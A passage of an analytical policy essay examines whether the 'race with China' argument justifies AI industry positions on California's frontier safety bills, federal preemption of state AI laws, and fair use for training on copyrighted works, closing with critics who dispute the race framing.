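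The public evidence suggests that the China argument mattered much less than the economic and open-source objections. Those objections appeared in nearly every letter, and Wiener amended the bill to meet some of them, for example by exempting developers who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model. None of the reported amendments addressed a concern about China. The website's warning also failed to persuade most legislators, who passed the bill easily in both chambers after the opponents had made their case.

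One likely reason is that state politicians are responsible for California's economy and not for America's position in the world, so a governor has a more immediate worry about companies leaving for Texas than about America losing its technological lead to China. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* observed that the industry relied widely on economic arguments against SB 1047, while national security arguments seemed especially powerful at the national level.

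Newsom's decision a year later supports the same conclusion. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which required the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents. DeepSeek had released R1 that January, so fear of China was a stronger reason to reject an AI safety law than it had been in 2024. But SB 53 was also less demanding than SB 1047 and based on the recommendations of experts Newsom had convened, and many of the earlier objections no longer applied. By then the companies were also asking the federal government to override state AI laws.

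## Federal override of state AI laws

A developer trains one model and sells it in every state. Making a separate version for California would be expensive, so companies tend to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. That is the best reason for Congress to override state laws on AI models, and it doesn't depend on competition with China. While California's SB 1047 was pending, Ball and Rozenshtein argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024) that only the federal government should regulate the models themselves. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), the law professor Oliver Roberts warned that California could "effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country".

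Roberts also feared that companies would have to meet 50 safety standards and report to 50 agencies. Lawfare gave the example of an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which would have required developers to pay for an outside inspection every year. If several states passed similar laws, a developer might need a different auditor for each state, all measuring different things.

Supporters of a federal override bring China into the debate by claiming that state AI laws burden only American companies. In OpenAI's March 2025 filing, Lehane wrote that state laws were "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". If Chinese developers ignore laws that American developers obey, each new law slows only the American developers.

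These two complaints call for different remedies. A single federal law, even a strict one, would solve the problem of having 50 state laws. But if the problem is that Chinese companies don't obey American rules, a federal law is hardly better than a state one, and the remedy is to have few rules at either level. OpenAI has asked for both remedies at different times.

### OpenAI's changing requests

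In 2023 OpenAI favoured licences for frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should act instead. By March 2025 it wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership. Companies that joined would keep the Commerce Department informed about their models' risks and abilities. In return they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on frontier model security.

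Lehane proposed no federal rules to replace the state ones and no penalty for a company that ignored the test results. Fortune (2025) contrasted the filing with Altman's earlier calls for regulation and summed up OpenAI's message as a warning that China would take the lead if the company didn't get its way.

That August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he asked California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had already agreed to work with CAISI, the federal testing centre, so it would have met California's requirements almost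 automatically.

Lehane told Newsom that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. He asked the governor to imagine the Space Race if regulations had encumbered California's aerospace industry. But he also wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, the state law would have added little to what OpenAI was about to do, and China would probably have gained little from it.

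The Space Race is also an odd precedent for the idea that safety rules make a country lose a race. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for about 20 months while it redesigned the Apollo spacecraft, and America still reached the moon first. Lehane could fairly reply that NASA was a single federal authority, while the complaint in the letter was about inconsistent states. That reply supports having one set of rules, but the letter included no request for a binding federal set.

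In the public version of the letter, OpenAI (2025) said it had "consistently argued" for federal guidelines. It had consistently wanted the federal government to write the rules, but its position on whether they should be mandatory had changed.

OpenAI changed its position again in June 2026, when its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a binding federal law. Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, protect unreleased model weights, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would test the most capable models before release. It couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Although OpenAI had asked in 2025 for "liability protections" for companies that took part in the scheme it proposed then, it now said the law should not give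 companies "blanket safe harbors".

OpenAI still wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks, but the blueprint never mentioned China. It justified preemption by the need for "regulatory certainty" and praised the states for reaching a "meaningful consensus" on frontier safety. It used the term "reverse federalism" for a process in which states work out the rules first and Congress then adopts them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) credited California, New York and Illinois with moving the country toward a common baseline.

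OpenAI may have had good reasons to change its mind. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the whole debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and the White House shifted too. Still, OpenAI was making the same request after it had stopped warning about China and inconsistent state laws, so the China argument can't have been essential to that request.

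### How many of the bills mattered

OpenAI cited 781 bills in its filing, and the figure soon grew to "1,000" in its public statements and in Congress. By June 2026 state legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), which also cites a Stanford count of 150 AI-related bills that became law in 2025.

In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the bills behind that count. About 40 per cent didn't really seem to be about AI. Of the rest, about 90 per cent imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. That leaves about 60 bills in every thousand. Adler doubted that more than 40 or so a year mattered for frontier development, and about 80 per cent of state bills never become law. If frontier bills fail at the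 same rate, about eight of those 40 would take effect. Applying the same proportions to OpenAI's figure of 781 gives about 31 relevant bills and six laws.

These estimates are rough, but Dean Ball, a prominent supporter of preemption, broadly agrees with them. Ball co-wrote the 2024 article calling for preemption and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, he conceded that the figure of 1,000 was accurate but needed "some nuance". The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites his estimate that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. The Institute for Family Studies found that 276 state bills that had become law ranged from budgets for AI research to bans on using AI to make child sexual abuse material.

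Very few bills dealt with frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared three of them in July 2025. All three focused on transparency and left out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as developers' liability.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the frontier laws that followed in California, New York and Illinois all require published safety frameworks, transparency reports and reports of serious incidents. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Audits could be harder to combine if several states demand their own, though the Forum singled out an audit requirement only in Illinois.

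One badly written Californian law could do more damage than 50 trivial ones, so a low count doesn't show that state laws do little harm. But Roberts can't easily argue both that California will dictate the rules for everyone and that companies will have to follow 50 different sets. If California dictates the rules, companies follow one set, and the objection is to California writing it.

The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's rules for high-risk systems. These laws affect thousands of companies, and their requirements vary from state to state. They could slow the spread of American AI at home, which matters to people who measure the lead by market share. They have much less effect on who trains the best model.

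### Whether Chinese companies escape state law

States can act against a Chinese company that has American customers and offices. In October 2024 more than a dozen state attorneys general sued TikTok, then owned by a Chinese company, over harm to children. Several states also banned DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025, which put no burden on American developers.

Lehane's claim is most plausible for open-weight models. A developer in Hangzhou with no offices or money in the United States could ignore a fine from California, and Americans could still download its model, but the developer could ignore a federal fine just as easily. The federal government has other means of pressure. For example, OpenAI's 2026 blueprint proposed barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. This would affect Chinese models through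 their customers, but a state could apply the same rule to its own purchases.

Some Chinese models also fall outside the state laws because they were trained with too little compute. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24. An American startup's model trained with that much compute would also be exempt.

Chinese companies would escape some American rules even if Congress preempted state laws. To reduce the burden on American developers, Congress would have to replace the state rules with weaker ones or with none. In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to preempt the state rules without replacing them.

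### The ten-year moratorium

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025, with Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave. Cruz said America would beat China by out-innovating it and warned against copying European regulation. Altman told the senators it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, and favoured a single, light-touch federal framework.

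Within days, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to Trump's budget bill, and the House passed the bill that month. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with no federal standard to replace them. Laws that promoted AI were exempt. Supporters used the budget bill because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority. Such a bill has to deal with federal money, so the Senate version tied the moratorium to broadband funding.

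Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple largely kept out of the public argument, according to The Verge's *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*, which named Amodei as the industry's one high-profile opponent of the ban. In the *New York Times* on 5 June, Amodei said he sympathised with the worry that a patchwork of laws would hurt America in its competition with China. But he thought AI was changing far too quickly for a ten-year freeze, and that a freeze without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. He wanted a federal law requiring the leading developers to publish how they test for and deal with serious risks.

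Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that has sponsored state safety bills, said he would gladly accept preemption in exchange for a strong federal safety law. But he said a moratorium would leave AI companies with no reason to negotiate one.

The moratorium's most damaging critics were Republicans. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to drop it. In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, made the same request, although they supported the rest of Trump's bill. Their states had passed laws on deepfakes, children's safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses, and the governors didn't want to lose them. They could oppose the moratorium and still believe that America should stay ahead of China, because they saw no reason why a state law such as Tennessee's against cloning a singer's voice would help China.

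Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worked out a five-year compromise with exceptions for some of these laws, but Blackburn then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition, because the measure's supporters, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it had clearly failed. According to Ball, it fell short of the 50 votes it needed.

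### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly criticized Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He mainly blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

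Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The charge has some basis, because large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, and Anthropic already employed people to do much of what a safety law would require. Such a company might well welcome a law that its smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

But SB 53 was a poor example because, as Amodei answered a week later, its main requirements applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which included Anthropic but not startups. He repeated that Anthropic would prefer a federal standard. He also argued that filling Chinese data centres with American chips was a greater risk to America's lead than one state law for the largest companies.

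Sacks's claim about the "frenzy" was even weaker, because Anthropic had backed a frontier safety law and nearly all of the thousand or so bills were about something else. OpenAI's president was funding a campaign against state regulation, yet the following June the company called SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois the foundation for a federal law. OpenAI's support implies that either it had joined the capture strategy Sacks alleged or the laws were less harmful than he believed.

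### The defence bill and the executive order

Cruz, who had promised to try again, published a legislative framework for AI in September 2025 and introduced the SANDBOX Act. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), the Act would let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies said were holding them back. In November, Republican leaders were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

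Trump wrote on social media that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". He didn't mention any particular law or say how much it would delay American developers. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called stripping states of their power over AI a subsidy to big technology companies. Thirty-six attorneys general, again from both parties, sent another letter against preemption. In December the negotiators left the measure out of the bill.

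Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December that described the United States as racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and presented excessive state regulation as an obstacle to winning. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws, and threatened the states that had them with the loss of some broadband money.

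An executive order can't override a state law by itself. The National Law Review made this point, citing Lehane's footnote about the need for an act of Congress. The order could make states hesitant to pass new laws, and the federal government might win some lawsuits on other constitutional grounds. But the order didn't create the single federal standard Trump had asked for. It directed his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, and the White House published it in March 2026.

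Just Security criticised the wording of the White House's proposal. The proposal took phrases such as "undue burden" from other areas of law, and they have no settled meaning in preemption cases. Courts would have to decide which state laws survived, so companies could wait years for the certainty the policy was meant to give them.

### China in the election campaigns

Supporters of preemption were also preparing for the 2026 elections. American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Facebook, had already run advertisements against antitrust bills, arguing that weakening American technology companies would help China. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees founded in 2025, applied the same argument to AI with far more money.

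The network's main funders are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), its stated mission includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and it wants national AI standards. It had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

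Some campaign advertisements mentioned China but not AI. Before the Texas primary in March, one of the network's committees ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and said he supported technology investment to "defeat China", but the Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in it. A vote for Gober is therefore weak evidence of a voter's views on state AI laws.

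Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit on the other side that supports AI safety rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that the group's network ran ads supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, and cited his apparent opposition to preemption. The network evidently thought that defending state AI laws would appeal to Republican voters.

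The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and groups favouring safety rules spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who said on election night that he wouldn't be "taking my cues" from either company. The safety groups had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so money can't have decided the race in any simple way. Axios concluded in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

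### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it included a federal safety law in exchange for limits on the states.

Much of the draft's framework came from the state laws. Large frontier developers would have to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, they would have to hire a federally licensed auditor to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

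In return, for three years states couldn't enforce laws that "specifically regulate" the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how companies sold and used AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most, and thought other cases would be difficult to decide. For example, if a state law on chatbots for children requires a company to change how it trains its model, a court would have to decide whether the law regulates development or use.

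The draft came close to the single strict rule that would answer the complaint about having 50 different state laws, but it did nothing about Chinese companies. If compliance costs let China catch up, preemption's supporters should worry more about an audit every six months than they did about SB 53's disclosure rules. OpenAI had proposed annual audits two days before the draft appeared, which suggests that it considered the cost of a demanding safety law bearable, even in a race.

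A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and within a week a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it preempted state laws so broadly that passing it as written would do more harm than good.

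Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising the plan and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It limited preemption to state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of AI security. The changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill didn't make preemption depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the transparency requirements, perhaps as compelled speech, the states' own requirements would stay blocked, a result similar to the moratorium.

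Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September. Congress could pass a federal law that sets only minimum standards and leaves stronger state laws in force. Every American would then have some protection, and California could still require more. But developers would still have to track 50 legislatures, so such a law would give up uniformity, which was the best argument for preemption.

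## Freedom to train on copyrighted work

Copyright is already federal law, so AI companies can't argue that it subjects them to 50 different sets of rules. Their case for training on books, articles and pictures without paying depends much more on competition with China. In OpenAI's March 2025 filing, Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had "unfettered access to data" and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

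### How OpenAI gets to a lost race

Lehane began with the law. He said OpenAI's models don't reproduce works for the public but learn patterns, linguistic structures and contextual insights from them, which makes training the kind of transformative use that the fair use doctrine protects. The rest of his argument is about competition:

1. More data, from more sources, makes better models.
2. Chinese developers will train on everything they can get, copyrighted or not, because Beijing supports them and is unlikely to respect foreign copyrights.
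3. If American developers lose fair use, they will have less data than their Chinese rivals.
4. China will then build the better models and win.

Lehane called this difference between the countries "copyright arbitrage". He added that stricter rules would do little for authors, because Chinese companies would copy their work anyway.

His requests were modest for such a dramatic warning. He wanted the government to oppose foreign copyright rules that slowed American companies, track how much data those companies could get, release more of its own data, and follow the lawsuits at home, "weighing in" where important principles were at risk. He did not ask for a new copyright statute.

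Google wanted the same freedom for practical reasons that did not depend on competition with China. It backed exceptions that "allow for the use of copyrighted, publicly available material for AI training", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, partly because they spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations. Google said that winning the AI race mattered to national security, but it never explicitly tied that to copyright, according to Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025).

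The executive order on fair use that Meta wanted wouldn't have bound any judge, because fair use is part of a statute that courts interpret.

### What licences would cost

The third step relies on the assumption that losing fair use means losing the data, but a developer could pay for the data instead. Platformer's columnist, who was open to the idea that some training is fair use, called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its developers had to license data.

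By March 2025, the News/Media Alliance had counted more than 100 publicly reported licensing deals, and OpenAI was among the buyers. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, valued News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years. HarperCollins licensed some of its books to a technology company for three years at $5,000 a title, half of which went to the author. At that price, licensing a million books for three years would cost $5 billion.

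Amodei expected the most advanced models to cost at least tens of billions of dollars, so a leading developer could afford a million books, though the expense would be large. A startup could not, and Lehane did mention "smaller, newer entrants with limited budgets". But pricing startups out would mainly reduce competition between American companies, with less effect on the lead of the best American models.

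OpenAI had two better arguments available. One is that training sets also include text from billions of web pages, many written by people nobody could identify or contact. A company can't negotiate with everyone who ever posted on a forum, as it can with News Corp. If it had to leave all that text out, its models might be noticeably worse, though Lehane didn't estimate by how much.

AI companies could also be held liable for past copying. American law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and more if the infringement was wilful. The news publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If each work counted separately, the minimum award would be about $8 billion. In its original complaint, the *New York Times* also asked the court to order the destruction of models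 trained on its articles. Losing those models would set OpenAI back much further than any licence fee, although a judge could award money instead.

### Copyright in China

Chinese law is less permissive than Lehane implied. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public to use data from lawful sources and not to infringe anyone's intellectual property. China's copyright statute lists the uses it permits without payment, and the list doesn't explicitly mention AI training.

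Chinese courts have enforced copyright against AI companies, though not harshly. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its image service had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In another Ultraman case that year, a Hangzhou court favoured being lenient about training data but strict about output. Chinese developers also face censorship. Under a 2024 technical standard, they are supposed to reject any source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that in China includes a lot of political material.

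Chinese developers' actual practice is closer to Lehane's description. In a 2024 paper on one of its models, DeepSeek listed about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. But Meta had downloaded books from the same library, and Anthropic had taken more than seven million copies from other pirate collections. Chinese developers therefore had no obvious advantage in books. They would gain one only if American courts made American companies stop while Chinese courts remained lenient.

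American companies could also train their models abroad. Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, supported fair use for training and drew on a survey of other countries' laws that found "an international equilibrium", though no true consensus. Japan and Singapore both have broad exceptions that cover AI training. An American developer that trained a model in Singapore would still be American. This weakens Lehane's argument, but it is also bad for authors, because a strict American rule might only move the copying abroad.

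### Chinese models in the American market

A ruling against fair use wouldn't by itself keep Chinese models out of the United States. American copyright law generally covers copying that happens in America, and a company in Hangzhou trains its models in China. A publisher could still sue over answers that reproduced its articles for American users. It could also argue that the model itself contains copies of its work, so distributing it in America infringes copyright. Courts elsewhere disagree about whether models contain such copies. In November 2025 a court in London found that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, and a week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics.

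According to Recital 106 of the European Union's AI Act, a developer selling a general-purpose model in Europe should respect European copyright rules wherever it trained the model, so that nobody gains an advantage by training where the law is weaker. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasted this with the American government's position.

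Congress could pass a similar law. The News/Media Alliance wanted transparency standards that would also apply to foreign developers offering services in America. Such a law would protect American developers from unfair competition at home, but it wouldn't affect Chinese sales elsewhere or make Chinese models less capable. It would therefore only partly address Lehane's argument, and only if the lead means market share.

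### Paying without asking

A compulsory licence would let developers use any work in return for a fee set by law. America already has one for music, which lets anyone record a cover version of a released song if they pay a set royalty. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed one for AI, with royalties based on developers' revenue.

This would largely answer the China argument, because American companies would have a new cost but could train on everything their Chinese rivals used, including the forum posts. It would also remove the need for thousands of separate contracts. Whoever collected the royalties would find it difficult to divide them among millions of authors, but that wouldn't slow down training.

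Many rights holders dislike compulsory licensing because it takes away their right to refuse. The News/Media Alliance called voluntary licensing "the foundation of our intellectual property marketplace" and wanted as little government intervention as possible. AI companies that expect to win on fair use also have little reason to offer a royalty. Compulsory licensing suits people who mainly want authors to be paid and American developers to have the data, but neither side in the lawsuits has made it their first choice.

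### Copyright as an American advantage

More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers, including Paul McCartney and Cate Blanchett, answered OpenAI and Google in an open letter to the White House, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, Euronews (2025) reported. They wrote that American leadership in AI "must not come at the expense of our essential creative industries". According to Fox News, they said arts and entertainment supported 2.3 million American jobs with $229 billion in annual wages and were the basis for American "soft power abroad".

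These figures show how much the country could lose if AI damaged its creative industries, but not that paying for training data would help America stay ahead in AI. The "soft power" point is more relevant to the race, since people who worry about Chinese AI often worry about Chinese influence, and Hollywood has spread American influence for a century.

The News/Media Alliance argued that AI itself depends on copyright, because models need reliable new writing and publishers will produce it only if they can earn money from it. It warned that models trained on low-quality synthetic text can degrade, which is known as model collapse. It also quoted OpenAI researcher Josh Tobin, who said data quality was probably the biggest factor in how good a model is. The publishers thus accept the first step of Lehane's argument and conclude that AI companies should pay for data as they pay for compute.

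That is a fair argument about who should bear the cost, but a weak one about China. If American publishers produce better journalism because AI companies pay them, Chinese developers can copy that journalism too. Any loss of quality would also take years to appear. And synthetic text isn't always harmful, since the reinforcement learning behind much of AI's progress in 2025 relied on it.

The publishers also argue that America shouldn't try to win by copying Chinese practice. More than 60 newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, which is suing OpenAI, printed an editorial saying that protecting owners' rights is what distinguishes America from "communist China". If the point of beating China is to preserve American principles, giving up one of them to win is partly self-defeating. OpenAI would answer that fair use is an American principle too, and that training has been legal all along.

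Some writers disagree with the publishers. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors who want to share their work widely, supports fair use for training. Many of its members are academics who study large collections of text.

### The Copyright Office and the White House

In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). MediaPost's *News Media Alliance Applauds U.S. Copyright Office's Report On Gen AI Training* reported that the Office also found that training involves several acts that could infringe copyright without a licence or an exception. The Office preferred to let the licensing market develop before the government stepped in. Trump fired the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report was released, and she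 challenged the dismissal in court.

On 23 July, the day he launched the AI Action Plan, Trump said nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for every article and book, and that "China's not doing it." In the same passage he said America was leading China "very, very substantially", according to the transcript in the Institute for Policy Innovation's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*. American companies built that lead while facing dozens of copyright lawsuits, so the lawsuits can't have held them back very much.

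Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that officials then told *Politico* that the courts should decide. The International Center for Law & Economics suggested that the plan might have left out copyright because of the limits of executive power. Two days before the speech, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would instead let people sue AI companies for training on their copyrighted work or personal data without explicit consent.

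The administration became more direct on 1 September 2026, when the Justice Department told a federal judge in New York that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) quotes the department's lawyers as writing that "paid licensing" would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage". They also said that AI would be critical to national security, according to the summary in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). The department made the filing in OpenAI's case, eighteen months after Lehane had asked the government to weigh in on the litigation.

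### What the judges decided

Judges deciding whether a use is fair weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the user copied, and how the use affects the market for the work. Staying ahead of China isn't one of them. But the list isn't exclusive, and courts sometimes consider the public benefit of the copying, so a judge could take the argument into account.

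The first two rulings on large language models came in June 2025, both from federal judges in San Francisco. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for past piracy, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, but the settlement gave it no licence for future training. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

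In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their work. But he thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model could flood the market with competing works. Neither judge relied on competition with China, but Chhabria did address the more general claim that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology, which he called "ridiculous". He wrote that if copyrighted works were as necessary as the companies said, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

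One company, Ross Intelligence, did raise national security directly with an appeals court. The legal technology startup, which has since closed, had built a search tool using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In March 2026 Ross told the court that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). In September it pointed the judges to the Justice Department's statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support Ross's defence (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*).

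Ross lost on 29 September, in the first American appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

This was a poor test of the China argument because America's lead didn't depend on a defunct legal search tool. Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) pointed out that Ross's AI also didn't generate text and that it competed directly with the product whose material it used. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, still thought the court's reasoning should worry the makers of generative AI (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*).

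The case in which the Justice Department intervened matters most to OpenAI. It combines suits by the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others before Judge Sidney Stein, who approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Blanchett joined one arguing that training licences are workable. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, agreed with OpenAI that training was probably fair use but said that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't.

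Stein had not ruled by mid-November, so Lehane's prediction remains untested. American developers have never been "left without fair use access". They kept training on copyrighted work throughout the litigation, and Alsup ruled that they could train on books they had bought.

Anthropic is the closest thing to a test case. In September 2025 it agreed to one of the largest copyright settlements ever, and seven months later it announced Mythos. Anthropic clearly kept its place at the frontier despite the one-off payment of $1.5 billion. Having to license everything would be a much heavier burden. But even if Stein rules against OpenAI, the company can appeal, buy licences, train abroad or ask Congress for a compulsory licence, and Lehane's warning holds only if none of these would work.

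## The case that the race framing is wrong

The companies and politicians who argue about chips, state laws and copyright nearly all agree that America is racing China and has to stay ahead. Some academics and China specialists disagree, for several different reasons that are easy to confuse. Accepting one doesn't require accepting the others, and a couple are hard to reconcile.

### What China says it wants

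Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Ó hÉigeartaigh has also called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

Transformer set out much of the evidence in a May 2026 article. The article draws on a paper its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the two sources aren't independent. China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It aims to spread the use of AI across the economy, as the 2015 Internet+ plan aimed to do for the internet. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country benefits from such technologies more by using them widely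 than by having them first.

China's actions mostly fit this. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, as a state project to build AGI would need to. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI would have to interact with the physical world, so they are less inclined to bet everything on bigger language models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. It also takes the H200 sales as a sign that Washington isn't racing consistently.

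There is also evidence for the race framing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive now calls it the company's primary objective. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any approach. That seems fair, but the national plan now includes general AI, which AI+ did not.

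Another critic of the race framing sees more rivalry in Beijing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the party leadership in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and calling AI "a strategic technology" in April 2025. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks Beijing follows a competitive logic much like Washington's, though within a system that still puts political control first.

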